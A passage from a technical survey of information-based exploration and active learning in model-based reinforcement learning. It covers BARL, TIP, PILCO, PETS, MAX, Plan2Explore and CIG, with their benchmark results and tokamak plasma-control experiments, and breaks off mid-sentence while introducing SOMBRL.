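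Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, address the same weakness in Gaussian processes. EPIG spreads queries over the target region but neglects the length scales and noise level on which its own calculations depend. BALD, applied to those settings, lines queries up along one axis or repeats them at the same point, and may leave much of the region unexplored. Their score adds the two:

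$$\mathrm{EPIG} + \beta \cdot \mathrm{BALD}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the sum is the information that a batch gives about the settings and a target label together. Because the two terms can differ greatly in size, Hvarfner and colleagues instead set $\beta$ to the mutual information between the settings and the target labels, so that learning the settings gets more weight when it would change the predictions. In tests with large batches and few rounds, batches chosen by the combined score produced more accurate models than standard starting designs.

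Like most acquisition functions, these scores evaluate only the next query, which is riskier when the goal is to improve predictions than when it is to learn parameters. Suppose a target label is "yes" exactly when two hidden switches match, each switch is independently on or off with equal probability, and each query reveals one switch. Knowing one switch leaves the target at 50%, so EPIG scores both queries at zero, even though together they would determine the target. BALD scores each query at one bit. The second label adds more information about the target once the first is known, so EPIG lacks the usual guarantee that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible score, which depends on diminishing returns.

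## Choosing transitions that reveal the best trajectory

A controller needs accurate predictions only in the states it will pass through. With a prediction-oriented score such as EPIG, the user supplies a sample of the inputs that matter. In a control problem, the user cannot supply this sample at the start, because the states a good controller visits depend on dynamics the learner has not yet learned.

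*An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mehta, Paria and colleagues, 2021) introduces Bayesian active reinforcement learning (BARL), which estimates the relevant states from the learner's posterior. BARL rates each possible query by how much it should reveal about the path the best policy would take.

BARL uses transition queries, in which the learner chooses any state and action and a simulator returns the next state. In a plain-language account of the work, Mehta and Neiswanger compare this to teleporting, since an ordinary agent would have to travel to each state. The setting suits slow simulators. For example, simulating 200 milliseconds of plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields, can take up to an hour.

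### Why the target is the trajectory

Mehta and colleagues chose to have the learner seek information about the optimal trajectory $\tau^*$, the sequence of states that the best policy visits from a given start. This trajectory covers exactly what the controller needs to know about the dynamics. If the learner sought information about the whole dynamics function instead, much of it would concern states that a good controller never enters. Seeking information about the optimal policy has a similar problem, because a policy assigns an action to every state, including those it never reaches.

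The score of a state $s$ and action $a$ is the expected drop in the entropy of this trajectory when the learner sees the next state $s'$:

$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\tau^*}(s,a) = H[\tau^* \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{s'}\,H[\tau^* \mid D, s, a, s'].$$

In this form the score is impractical, because a trajectory is a long list of correlated states with no formula for their joint distribution. As in BALD, the symmetry of mutual information lets the two unknowns change places:

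$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\tau^*}(s,a) = H[s' \mid s, a, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^*}\,H[s' \mid s, a, D, \tau^*].$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about the next state, and the second is the uncertainty that would remain if it knew the best trajectory. Both entropies now concern a single next state. With a Gaussian process for each component $i$ of the state, the forecast is Gaussian, and its entropy depends only on its variance $v_i$, which includes the measurement noise. Given $n$ sampled trajectories $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$, the score becomes

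$$\mathrm{EIG}_{\tau^*}(s,a) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \left[\log v_i(s,a \mid D) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log v_i(s,a \mid D \cup \tau_j)\right].$$

Suppose the state has one component, the learner has no data, the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.1. A query anywhere would give 1.73 bits about the dynamics. If every sampled trajectory passes through the queried point, knowing the trajectory would cut the variance there from 1.1 to 0.1, so the query scores the full 1.73 bits. If half the trajectories pass through the point and the others stay far away, it scores 0.86 bits. If none comes near, the score is zero, however uncertain the learner is about that point.

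The last step is approximate because BARL treats the transitions on a sampled trajectory only as extra noiseless data. Learning that the trajectory is optimal would also rule out any dynamics under which another trajectory would be better, but the estimate ignores this.

### The algorithm

BARL starts from one random transition and then repeats these steps:

1. Fit the Gaussian processes to the transitions so far. Each one predicts the change in one component of the state.
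2. Draw 15 dynamics functions from the posterior. Each is a complete guess at how the system behaves.
3. Draw a start state and plan from it in each sampled function, which gives 15 trajectories.
4. Add each trajectory in turn to the data and compute the variance that would remain at every candidate query.
5. Score 1,000 candidates, query the highest-scoring one and store the result.

The planner in step 3 uses model-predictive control. It searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward over the next few steps, carries out the first, and plans again from the new state. The search is a version of the cross-entropy method, which tries random action sequences, keeps the best few, and draws new sequences similar to those. After training, the same planner controls the system using the posterior mean.

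Like BARL, Thompson sampling draws dynamics from the posterior and plans in them, but its agent then carries out the plan. BARL uses the plans only to find out which transitions matter, so they do not have to be very good. Mehta and colleagues shortened the planning horizon for the sampled functions on one task and cut the number of search rounds on another. Performance hardly changed until the search was down to a single round of random guesses. A controller that had to perform the task with the same reduced planning did much worse.

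### PILCO and planning with sampled dynamics

Gaussian process dynamics models were in use well before BARL. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) gives a full account of PILCO (probabilistic inference for learning control). It starts from a weakness of methods that plan with a single best-fitting model. Long predictions often leave the region covered by the data, where the model's output is essentially arbitrary, but planning with a single deterministic model treats that output as certain.

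PILCO begins with random actions and fits a Gaussian process to the recorded transitions. It predicts the distribution of the state at each step of an episode under the current policy, computes the expected cost, and uses the gradient of that cost to improve the policy's parameters. When the policy stops improving, PILCO runs it on the real system, adds the new transitions to the data, and repeats from the fitting step.

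Predicting many steps ahead is difficult because the state is uncertain after the first step, and passing an uncertain input through a Gaussian process gives a distribution with no simple form. PILCO uses moment matching, which approximates this distribution with a Gaussian of the same mean and covariance. It can then compute the expected cost and its gradient in closed form.

It also treats uncertainty about the model as if it were new noise at every step. Suppose a system drifts by the same unknown amount each step, and the learner's estimate of that amount has a standard deviation of 1. After ten steps, the learner's uncertainty about the system's position has a standard deviation of 10, because the same error adds up ten times. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation would be only about 3.2.

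Sampling a whole dynamics function keeps the error consistent along the trajectory, which is why BARL plans in sampled functions. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* develops this kind of sampling, and *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) also applies it to PILCO on a simulated cart and pole. The method draws a function $f$ from the prior and corrects it to fit the data:

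$$f_{\text{post}}(x) = f(x) + \mathbf{k}(x)^{\top}\left(K + \sigma_n^2 I\right)^{-1}\big(\mathbf{y} - \mathbf{f} - \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ lists the values of the drawn function at the observed inputs, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is a random draw of the measurement noise. Once the program has solved for the correction, it can evaluate the function at any new state with little further computation, which matters because a planner evaluates it thousands of times.

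PILCO's objective has no term that rewards gaining information. It gathers data by running the policy that its current model predicts is best, although Deisenroth and colleagues describe a cost function that makes such a policy explore to some extent. Suppose the reward is $e^{-x^2/2}$, where $x$ is the distance from the goal. If the mean predicted state is 3 units from the goal, increasing the standard deviation of the prediction from 0 to 2 raises the expected reward from 0.01 to 0.18. If the mean is at the goal, the same increase lowers the expected reward from 1 to 0.45. The policy therefore favors uncertain outcomes when the predicted states are far from the goal and avoids them when the predicted states are close to it.

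### How many samples BARL needed

Mehta and colleagues tested BARL on five simulated tasks. In the first, the lava path, a moving point has to pass through a narrow gap between two pools of lava. The second task is to swing up a pendulum, and the third is to swing up a pole on a cart. In the fourth, a controller adjusts the power injected into a tokamak to hold the plasma pressure at a target, and in the fifth, a two-jointed arm reaches for a point. A method counted as solving a task when it performed as well as the same planner with the true dynamics.

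The table gives the median number of transitions over five runs, with the ratio to BARL's number in brackets. The Gaussian process controller has the same model and planner as BARL but acts only to maximize reward, so it collects data as a by-product. Dynamics-only information gain can query any state, as BARL can, and picks the transition whose result is most uncertain. PETS plans with an ensemble of neural networks. The last column covers three model-free methods, which learn a policy without learning the dynamics.

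| Task | BARL | Gaussian process controller | Dynamics-only information gain | PETS | Model-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava path | 11 | 41 (3.7) | 41 (3.7) | 600 (55) | none solved it |
| Pendulum | 16 | 46 (2.9) | 46 (2.9) | 5,200 (325) | 6,000 to 57,000 (375 to 3,563) |
| Cart and pole | 91 | 161 (1.8) | 121 (1.3) | 1,625 (18) | 18,000 to 31,000 (198 to 341), one failed |
| Plasma pressure | 96 | 36 (0.4) | failed | 300 (3.1) | 6,000 to 16,000 (63 to 167) |
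| Reaching arm | 251 | 751 (3.0) | failed | 700 (2.8) | 13,000 to 23,000 (52 to 92), one failed |

According to the paper's abstract, BARL needs 5 to 1,000 times less data than model-based methods and 1,000 to 100,000 times less than model-free ones. The table shows smaller savings. The largest ratio of a model-based method's count to BARL's is 325, and most are below 5. Of the ten model-free results with a number, only one is more than 1,000 times BARL's count, and none is close to 100,000 times. The ratios might be larger for runs that never solved a task, but those cannot be calculated.

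Much of the gap between BARL and both PETS and the model-free methods also comes from the Gaussian process, which learns smooth, low-dimensional dynamics from very few points. The plain Gaussian process controller needed fewer samples than PETS on four of the five tasks without any deliberate exploration. Comparing BARL with that controller is therefore a better measure of the benefit of choosing the data, and BARL needed roughly two to four times fewer samples on four tasks. Part of this saving comes from BARL's ability to query any state directly, while the controller had to reach states through its own actions. Mehta and Neiswanger acknowledge that this puts the methods without transition queries at some disadvantage.

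On plasma pressure, BARL needed 96 samples and the plain controller only 36, probably because a controller trying to hold the pressure at its target already gathers data near the target, so deliberate exploration adds little. Deliberate exploration helps more on the lava path, where a reward-seeking agent has to cross dangerous ground to find out whether the crossing is safe. BARL instead queried points near the start first, then moved along the planned paths as it learned each stretch.

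Transition queries alone do not explain the results, since dynamics-only information gain also used them and failed on two tasks. In one run on the reaching arm, Mehta and colleagues compared the models learned with the two scores. BARL's model had much larger errors on random states and actions, but it was more accurate on the transitions that the planner actually used. Only BARL solved the task, so selecting the model with the better overall accuracy would have meant selecting the one that failed.

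Choosing each query takes a lot of computation. BARL needed about 15 to 19 seconds per query on the plasma task, and four to seven minutes on the reaching arm, where most of the time went into planning in the sampled functions. This is reasonable when a query takes an hour of simulation, but not when it takes a millisecond.

### Scoring a whole path

On a physical machine, an agent cannot query transitions from any state it chooses, so it has to collect data along a path. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) extends BARL's score to this setting. Its method, trajectory information planning (TIP), rates a whole planned sequence of actions by how much it would reveal about the optimal trajectory.

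An agent that looks only at the next transition has no reason to cross states it already understands, even though the most informative region may lie beyond them. Adding up the BARL scores along a path would overstate how informative the path is, because neighbouring states give overlapping information, much like near-copies of an image in a batch.

Let $X$ be the states and actions along a planned path and $S'$ the set of next states the agent would observe. TIP looks for the path with the lowest cost

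$$C_{\tau^*}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau^*}\,H[S' \mid D \cup \tau^*] - H[S' \mid D],$$

which is minus the joint information gain. For a Gaussian process, the next states have a joint Gaussian forecast with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so the gain is

$$-C_{\tau^*}(X) \approx \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\det \Sigma_{D} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\det \Sigma_{D \cup \tau_j}\right].$$

The determinant accounts for the overlap. Take two points 0.2 length scales apart, with prior variance 1 and noise variance 0.1, and suppose all the sampled trajectories pass through both. Each point alone gives 1.73 bits, but both together give 2.32 rather than 3.46, so the second adds only 0.59.

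At every step, TIP samples dynamics functions and plans the best trajectory under each, as BARL does. It then searches for the action sequence with the lowest cost, carries out the first action and adds the observed transition to the data. While gathering data, it uses reward only to determine which trajectories are optimal. Afterwards, the agent performs the task by planning for reward.

The agent's planned path is a prediction, and the real system may depart from it. TIP therefore replans after each observation. In *Active Learning of Flows from Curve Observations using Gaussian Processes*, Reichel and Hirche (2026) account for this deviation when planning. Their planner looks for the path that most reduces uncertainty about the dynamics, and ends the path where the expected deviation reaches a set limit rather than after a fixed duration.

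Mehta and colleagues tested TIP on five tasks, again reporting the median number of transitions over five runs. The plasma pressure task is similar but not identical to the earlier one, and a second plasma task adds a target for the plasma's rotation. Four of the methods in the table use the same model and planner as TIP, so they differ from it only in how they choose data.

| Method | Pendulum | Cart and pole | Plasma pressure | Pressure and rotation | Reaching arm |
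|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP | 21 | 131 | 46 | 201 | 251 |
| TIP with summed scores | 36 | 141 | 76 | over 500 | over 400 |
| Joint information about the dynamics | 36 | 161 | 276 | over 500 | over 1,000 |
| Gaussian process controller | 46 | 201 | 76 | over 500 | 751 |
| BARL, with transition queries | 21 | 111 | 186 | over 500 | 251 |
| PETS | 5,600 | 1,630 | 330 | 400 | 700 |

TIP needed between a third and two thirds as many samples as the plain controller on the four tasks that both solved. Joint scoring beat summing on all four, though by very little on the cart and pole. On the reaching arm, the summed version ran out of computing time at 400 samples. On the three larger tasks, seeking information about the dynamics worked poorly compared with seeking information about the trajectory. As with BARL, TIP's model was the most accurate on the points the controller used, but not on random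 points.

TIP did better than BARL on both plasma tasks, even though BARL could query any state, including every state on TIP's path. Mehta and colleagues suspect that BARL's search is the cause. BARL picks the best of a random set of candidates, while TIP optimises its path and always begins from a realistic start state. On the tasks where TIP needed fewer samples, it also collected more information per action by BARL's own measure. The result on plasma pressure in the first paper may therefore reflect a weak search as well as an easy task.

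The paper also reports results for an upper confidence bound method and Thompson sampling, both with neural network models. The upper confidence bound method needed 480 samples on plasma pressure and 6,600 on the reaching arm, while Thompson sampling needed 420 and 4,500. Neither solved the other three tasks. These results are weak evidence about the two rules, since the change of model could account for most of the difference.

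A second set of tests covered open-loop control, in which the agent plans a full sequence of actions once and carries it out without corrections. TIP needed 41 and 51 samples on two artificial regulation problems and 41 on the lava path. Planning for reward with the same model took 91, 61 and 101 on the same three problems. Bayesian optimisation, which used only the total reward of each attempt and not the transitions, took 210, 60 and more than 2,000.

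### Information planning in real time

Writing $N$ for the transitions collected, $H$ for the length of an episode, $n$ for the number of sampled trajectories, and $p$ for the number of action sequences the planner tries, each of $h$ actions, one decision by TIP takes on the order of

$$n\left[(N+H)^3 + p\,h\,(N+H)^2\right]$$

operations. In practice it took 22 seconds on plasma pressure, 40 on the pendulum and 425 on the reaching arm. A control step in the plasma task lasts 0.2 seconds, so TIP could not have steered a real plasma. About 90% of the time it spent choosing actions on that task went into recompiling code, but without that overhead a decision would still have taken more than eight seconds. The open-loop version has an easier time, because it can plan between attempts.

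Both plasma tasks were simulations. Mehta and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,479 past runs of DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, and used those networks as the true dynamics. The method also depends on a Gaussian process being able to represent the system, which becomes harder with more state variables.

In *Task-Oriented Active Learning of Residual Dynamics for Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, Aoki, Lee and colleagues (2026) present a much faster approximation. Their controller drives a simulated off-road vehicle and makes 20 decisions a second. Before each decision, it already predicts 32 possible paths and favours those with a low task cost. The new method reuses these paths. For each one, it computes how much an observation in the first 1.5 seconds would reduce the model's variance near the end of the path, four seconds ahead. It gives this reduction more weight if the path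 is good for the task. The method does not plan in sampled dynamics, and it computes the variance reduction from the current posterior covariance alone.

The table shows the percentage of 135 runs in which the vehicle reached its goal within ten seconds. The model received every transition with frequent updates and one in ten with infrequent updates.

| Method | Frequent updates | Infrequent updates |
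|---|---|---|
| No learning, approximate physics only | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| Learning without deliberate exploration | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| Joint information about the dynamics | 65.2 | 68.9 |
| Variance reduction without task weighting | 77.0 | 67.4 |
| Variance reduction with task weighting | 91.9 | 95.6 |
| True dynamics | 100 | 100 |

The vehicle was less reliable with learning than without it unless the data were relevant to the task. Aoki and colleagues suggest that a correction learned from the wrong region can mislead the controller more than no correction would. In one run they examined closely, their method's predictions were worse than those of the other methods early on but better shortly before the goal. The terrain effects were synthetic and free of noise, and Aoki and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a physical vehicle.

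### Eight shots on the DIII-D tokamak

In *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks*, Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) used a Gaussian process to choose settings on DIII-D itself, with the goal of preventing tearing instabilities. These instabilities form islands in the magnetic field that let energy escape, and they can end in a disruption that damages the machine. Microwave heating at the right place in the plasma can suppress them, but physicists often struggle to find the right heating profile. Each run of the machine, called a shot, lasts a few seconds, and the team had two hours.

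The choice was much simpler than TIP's. The heating stayed fixed during each shot, so the learner did not choose individual transitions. It described a heating profile by the centre, width and height of a bell curve. The Gaussian process used these values and the target plasma pressure to predict how long the plasma would stay stable.

Eight shots are too few to learn this from scratch, so Sonker and colleagues started from a neural network. The network simulates a shot in 20-millisecond steps, and a separate classifier estimates when an instability would begin. The average predicted time is the prior mean of a Gaussian process, which then learns how far the real machine's results differ from that prediction. The network was too slow to retrain in the few minutes between shots, but the Gaussian process could be updated immediately after each one. The Gaussian process had also learned from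 125 past shots before the session. In a replay of historical data, a Gaussian process without the network's prediction needed more than 500 trials to find consistently good settings.

For each shot, the learner chose the heating profile with the highest upper confidence bound on the stable time at that shot's target pressure. Thompson sampling and another common rule had performed about as well in the replay, but Sonker and colleagues preferred the upper confidence bound because they could easily adjust its weight on uncertainty during the session. The machine did not reproduce the requested profile exactly, so they updated the model with the measured profile.

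Four of the eight shots (50%) avoided a tearing instability. Sonker and colleagues compared them with 61 past shots that had similar settings, high pressure and manually chosen heating, of which 14 (23%) stayed stable. The paper reports the difference in success rate as an improvement of 117%. The plasma stayed stable for 3,339 milliseconds on average, compared with 2,424 in the past shots.

Sonker and colleagues acknowledge that eight shots are too few for statistical significance. If each shot had the historical 23% chance of success, four or more successes out of eight would happen about 9% of the time. The successes came on the first, second, fifth and eighth shots, so there is no visible improvement during the session. The comparison of stable times is also hard to interpret. The paper describes the historical figure as the average time to an instability. If that figure covers only the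 shots that became unstable, the right comparison is with the four failures, which lasted 2,320 milliseconds on average. The team ran no shots that followed the neural network alone or gave uncertainty no weight, so the experiment cannot show whether exploring helped.

A learner using the upper confidence bound values uncertainty only where the outcome might be good. It would never choose a profile that is almost certain to fail, even if the failure would show exactly where stability ends. It also counts only the uncertainty about the profile it is about to try, and ignores what the shot would reveal about other profiles. A learner using TIP, by contrast, would accept an unstable plasma during training if the path revealed enough about the best trajectory.

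López, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Active Learning of Ion Loss-Cone Boundaries in Tokamaks*, do look for information in a fusion problem. They simulate single ions near the plasma's edge and want to know which combinations of energy and direction send an ion into the wall. Their score for a new simulation is

$$\kappa\,\sigma(x) - |g(x)|,$$

where $g$ is the estimated log-odds that the ion is lost, $\sigma$ its uncertainty and $\kappa$ a constant. An ion that is almost certainly confined scores as badly as one that is almost certainly lost, because neither would help to locate the boundary. An upper confidence bound on $g$ would instead keep selecting the ions most likely to be lost.

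Their program mainly spreads new simulations over the regions it cannot yet classify, and uses the score to break ties. With 1,045 simulations, it mapped parts of the boundary about twelve times as finely in each direction as a uniform grid of 1,024. By design, it simulated many ions that hit the wall, 422 compared with 143 on the grid. Each of these simulations takes only computing time, whereas each unstable plasma on DIII-D used up one of the team's eight shots.

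## Exploring with learned world models and ensemble disagreement

BARL and TIP rely on Gaussian processes, which learn smooth, low-dimensional systems from very few transitions. Many control problems have far more dimensions. One standard simulated humanoid has 67 state variables, and an agent that sees 64-by-64-pixel colour images receives 12,288 numbers at each step. For such problems, researchers use ensembles of neural networks and treat disagreement between the networks as a measure of what the agent has yet to learn.

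### Why neural networks replaced Gaussian processes

*Gaussian processes for sample efficient reinforcement learning with RMAX-like exploration* (Jung and Stone, 2012) tests GP-RMAX, an early attempt to explore with Gaussian process dynamics, on four small control problems. The agent is optimistic about transitions it is uncertain of, so it visits unexplored states first. It plans on a uniform grid over all states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 20 points per variable, two variables need 400 grid points and six need 64 million.

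Other planners avoid the grid, but the Gaussian process still has limits. Exact fitting takes time proportional to the cube of the number of transitions, and the usual kernels assume that the dynamics are smooth. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) point out that this assumption often fails for robots, because their motion changes abruptly when they touch something. Neural networks can represent these abrupt changes and learn from large datasets, but with little data they overfit, and their predictions far into the future are poor.

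### PETS and its two kinds of variance

Chua and colleagues addressed this weakness with PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling). Each network in PETS predicts a mean $\mu$ and a noise variance $\sigma^2$ for every component of the next state. For one component with observed value $s'$, training minimises the sum over all transitions of

$$\frac{(s' - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2} + \log \sigma^2.$$

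The first term penalises errors that are large relative to the predicted noise. The second penalises large variances, so the loss is lowest when the predicted variance matches the average squared error.

A single network of this kind estimates noise but not epistemic uncertainty. Its predicted variance is arbitrary for inputs unlike the training data, because the loss does not constrain it there. PETS therefore trains five networks, each on $N$ transitions drawn at random with replacement from the $N$ recorded ones. Each resample leaves out about 37% of the recorded transitions, so the networks train on different data and their predictions tend to diverge where data are scarce.

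The law of total variance then separates epistemic uncertainty from noise. Suppose two networks both predict that a robot will move 2 cm, each with a noise variance of 0.25. The epistemic variance is zero, so all the uncertainty is noise. If one network instead predicts 1 cm and the other 3 cm, each with a noise variance of 0.01, the epistemic variance is 1 and noise adds only 0.01 to the total.

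To plan, PETS simulates many copies of the current state, called particles, under each candidate sequence of actions. Each particle draws its next state from the forecast of one of the five networks. The agent picks the sequence with the highest average reward and, like BARL's planner, replans after each action. In one version a particle switches networks at random at every step, while in another it keeps the same network throughout, because the true dynamics do not change during the plan. Keeping the same network makes it possible to separate noise, which appears as spread among particles that follow one network, from ignorance about the dynamics, which appears as differences between networks.

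On half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS needed an eighth as many samples as Soft Actor-Critic, a leading model-free method of the time, and 1/125 as many as Proximal Policy Optimization. But it used its uncertainty only to avoid overconfident plans. It chose the actions with the highest expected reward, regardless of how much it could learn from them. Chua and colleagues noted that epistemic uncertainty would be especially useful for directing exploration, but left this to later work.

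### The noisy television problem

A simple way to encourage exploration is to reward the agent for being wrong. After each transition, the agent receives a bonus equal to the error of its own prediction:

$$r = \lVert f(s, a) - s' \rVert^2,$$

where $f$ is the learned dynamics model. Familiar transitions should earn little because the model predicts them well, so the agent should move on to unfamiliar ones.

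The rule fails when part of the environment is random. If a maze contains a television that shows a new random picture at every step, no amount of data lets the agent predict the next picture. Its prediction error stays high, so it can collect the bonus forever by watching the screen instead of exploring.

Disagreement can fall with more data even when prediction error does not. Suppose the screen shows +1 or −1 with equal probability. The best single prediction is 0, and its squared error is 1 every time. The networks in an ensemble all approach this average as they learn from the screen. After $n$ pictures, the variance of their estimates is about $1/n$, so 100 pictures reduce the disagreement to about 0.01 while the prediction error remains about 1. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) describe the same effect in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy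 Estimators*.

Another defence is to ignore whatever the agent cannot influence. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module learns features of the observations that help it infer the agent's last action, and measures prediction error only in those features. This filters out a television that changes by itself. It fails if the agent has the remote control, because the picture then changes in response to an action but its content is still random.

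*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that bonuses based on information gain fade to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the dynamics and rewards. This is another advantage of information gain when the agent has a task, because a bonus that persists changes the problem the agent is solving and can keep it from the best policy. The proof applies to information gain itself, which an ensemble only approximates, and an ensemble can miss some epistemic uncertainty altogether.

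### MAX and planning for disagreement

An agent rewarded for prediction error receives the bonus only after it reaches a surprising state. It then learns to return to that state, and has to unlearn this once the state is no longer surprising. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, call such methods reactive. Their alternative, MAX, predicts where the networks in its ensemble would disagree and plans how to get there.

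MAX scores a state and action by $u(s, a)$, the expected information gain about the dynamics. This is the BALD score with the next state in place of a label. The agent needs only the networks' predictions to compute it, so it can score transitions it has never made.

For continuous states, the networks' averaged forecast is a mixture of Gaussians, whose entropy has no closed form. MAX instead uses Rényi's quadratic entropy, $-\ln \int p(x)^2\,dx$, which has a closed form for such mixtures. Shyam and colleagues also replaced most of each predicted variance with a fixed upper limit, because in an almost deterministic environment the agent might otherwise waste effort making the networks agree about tiny amounts of noise.

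The agent repeats four steps:

1. Train the ensemble on all the transitions so far.
2. Use the ensemble as a simulator, with a randomly chosen network generating each imagined step and $u(s,a)$ as the reward.
3. Find the policy that collects the most of this reward, starting from the current state.
4. Follow that policy in the real environment and store the new transitions.

In the first test, the agent started near the left end of a chain of 50 states and could step left or right. The effects of the two actions were swapped in about half the states, so always choosing "right" did not work, and an agent acting at random was very unlikely to reach the far end. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two reward-seeking methods had tried only 40% of them after 60 episodes, although they were not designed to cover the chain. When Shyam and colleagues made the leftmost state behave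 randomly, MAX took longer but still explored the chain.

A fairer comparison came from a four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, by which time the reactive methods were about halfway. One of the reactive methods used the same disagreement reward as MAX but learned its policy from past experience instead of imagined transitions, so the difference between the two came from planning. On half-cheetah, MAX explored without a task, then used its learned models to plan running and flipping. Models trained on data from planned exploration performed better than those trained on data from reactive exploration.

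These results depended on large ensembles. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration (2020)* found that MAX beat a rival method with 16 or more networks but did worse with fewer. If each network fills a whole GPU, as perception models for robots often do, an ensemble of 16 or 32 is impractical.

### Plan2Explore and exploration from images

Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, keeps the ensemble small by separating vision from prediction. A world model learns to compress each image into a shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and to predict how the latent state changes with the agent's actions. Only a set of small networks on top of it forms the ensemble. Each one predicts the $d$ numbers that describe the next observation, and the exploration reward is their average variance:

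$$r(s, a) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \operatorname{Var}_k\big[f_k(s, a)_i\big],$$

where $f_k(s,a)_i$ is component $i$ of the prediction of network $k$. As with a Gaussian process, this ranks transitions by information gain only if the noise is the same everywhere.

The agent learns its exploration policy from simulated experience. The world model starts from recorded latent states and predicts short sequences of future latent states without generating images, and the policy learns to reach states where ensemble disagreement is high. The agent then follows this policy in the real environment, and the new data improve both the world model and the ensemble.

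The agent needs no task during this phase. When a user later specifies a reward, the agent can train a second policy inside the same world model, with either no further experience of the environment or a few more episodes. On control tasks with image inputs, Sekar and colleagues reported that Plan2Explore outperformed earlier methods for exploring without rewards and almost matched an agent that had received the task's rewards. The result made disagreement a standard exploration reward for world models, though the networks and benchmarks date from 2020.

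### Counting the same information repeatedly

Plan2Explore scores every imagined step separately. In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) object that this counts the same information several times. If the networks disagree about what lies beyond a junction in a maze, an imagined path collects the full reward every time it returns to the junction, although the first visit would settle much of the disagreement. The same problem arises when a learner fills a batch with near-copies of one image.

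The information that a whole path gives about the dynamics parameters $w$ splits into one term per step:

$$I(w; s_1, \dots, s_T \mid D) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I(w; s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}, D).$$

Each term counts only the information that earlier steps have not revealed. TIP computes joint information exactly for a Gaussian process, but neural networks have no exact formula, so conditional information gain (CIG) approximates the terms with an ensemble.

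Let $\delta_k^{(t)}$ be the difference between the prediction of network $k$ at step $t$ and the average prediction of all $M$ networks. The overlap between steps $j$ and $t$ is

$$K_{jt} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M} \delta_k^{(j)} \cdot \delta_k^{(t)}.$$

The value $K_{tt}$ is the total disagreement at one step, which is Plan2Explore's reward up to a constant factor. The overlap is large when each network deviates from the average in a similar direction at both steps. The CIG reward is

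$$r_t = \log\!\Big(K_{tt} + \sigma^2 d - \mathbf{k}^{\top}\big(K_{<t} + \sigma^2 d\, I\big)^{-1}\mathbf{k}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{k}$ lists the overlaps of step $t$ with the earlier steps, $K_{<t}$ holds the overlaps among those earlier steps, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, estimated from the average errors of the ensemble. This has the same form as the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, with overlap in disagreement taking the place of the kernel.

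Suppose two steps each have a disagreement of 1 and the noise term $\sigma^2 d$ is 0.1. If their disagreements are unrelated, the quantity inside the logarithm is 1.1 for both. If the second step repeats the first exactly, its quantity drops to about 0.19. Plan2Explore would give both steps the same reward in either case.

The limit on an ensemble's information gain, 2.32 bits for five networks, is also a problem because a single observation with hundreds of components can use up the whole amount, leaving nothing to reward at later steps. CIG avoids the limit by adding up the disagreement over all components, so $K$ contains one number for each pair of steps instead of a full matrix. But the total reward is then no longer a bound on the true information gain, despite the method's name. When Joseph and colleagues removed this simplification in a maze test, exploration stalled early and never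 recovered.

The experiments compared CIG with six other exploration methods on 12 tasks, using image inputs and no task rewards. Every method used the same type of world model and imagined paths of 15 steps, with five repetitions per task. In a sequence of seven rooms, CIG reached the goal about ten times as often as Plan2Explore. It also had the widest lead on a task in which a robot arm rearranges three cubes. Neighbouring steps in that task often test the same gap in the model, which is when the correction should help. On a tabletop task with few configurations to discover, Plan2Explore reached full coverage first.

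Five of the tasks included a version of the noisy television. In three gridworlds, a useless action randomly changed the colours of the floor or of an orb. CIG and Plan2Explore still solved these three tasks regularly, while the other five methods almost never did. One of those five methods multiplied Plan2Explore's reward by a bonus for states that were new within the current episode, so including disagreement in the reward was not enough. Plan2Explore lost some coverage in a maze where the agent could change the wall colours, which suggests that disagreement does not fully protect against such distractions in practice.

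Across all 12 tasks, CIG had the best average score, and its estimated probability of beating any given rival on a random task was at least 0.79. However, a method that aims only for varied states solved one gridworld about twice as often as CIG, though its performance fell sharply when the distracting colours were added. CIG targets information about all the dynamics, whereas TIP favours information that matters for the best trajectory. CIG's broader target suits an agent that does not yet know its task, but may waste effort if the task is known.

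### Adding uncertainty to a task reward

Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, use the same kind of uncertainty when the agent has a task. After each episode, their method fits a model with mean prediction $\mu_n$ and epistemic standard deviation $\sigma_n$. It then chooses the policy $\pi$ with the highest value of

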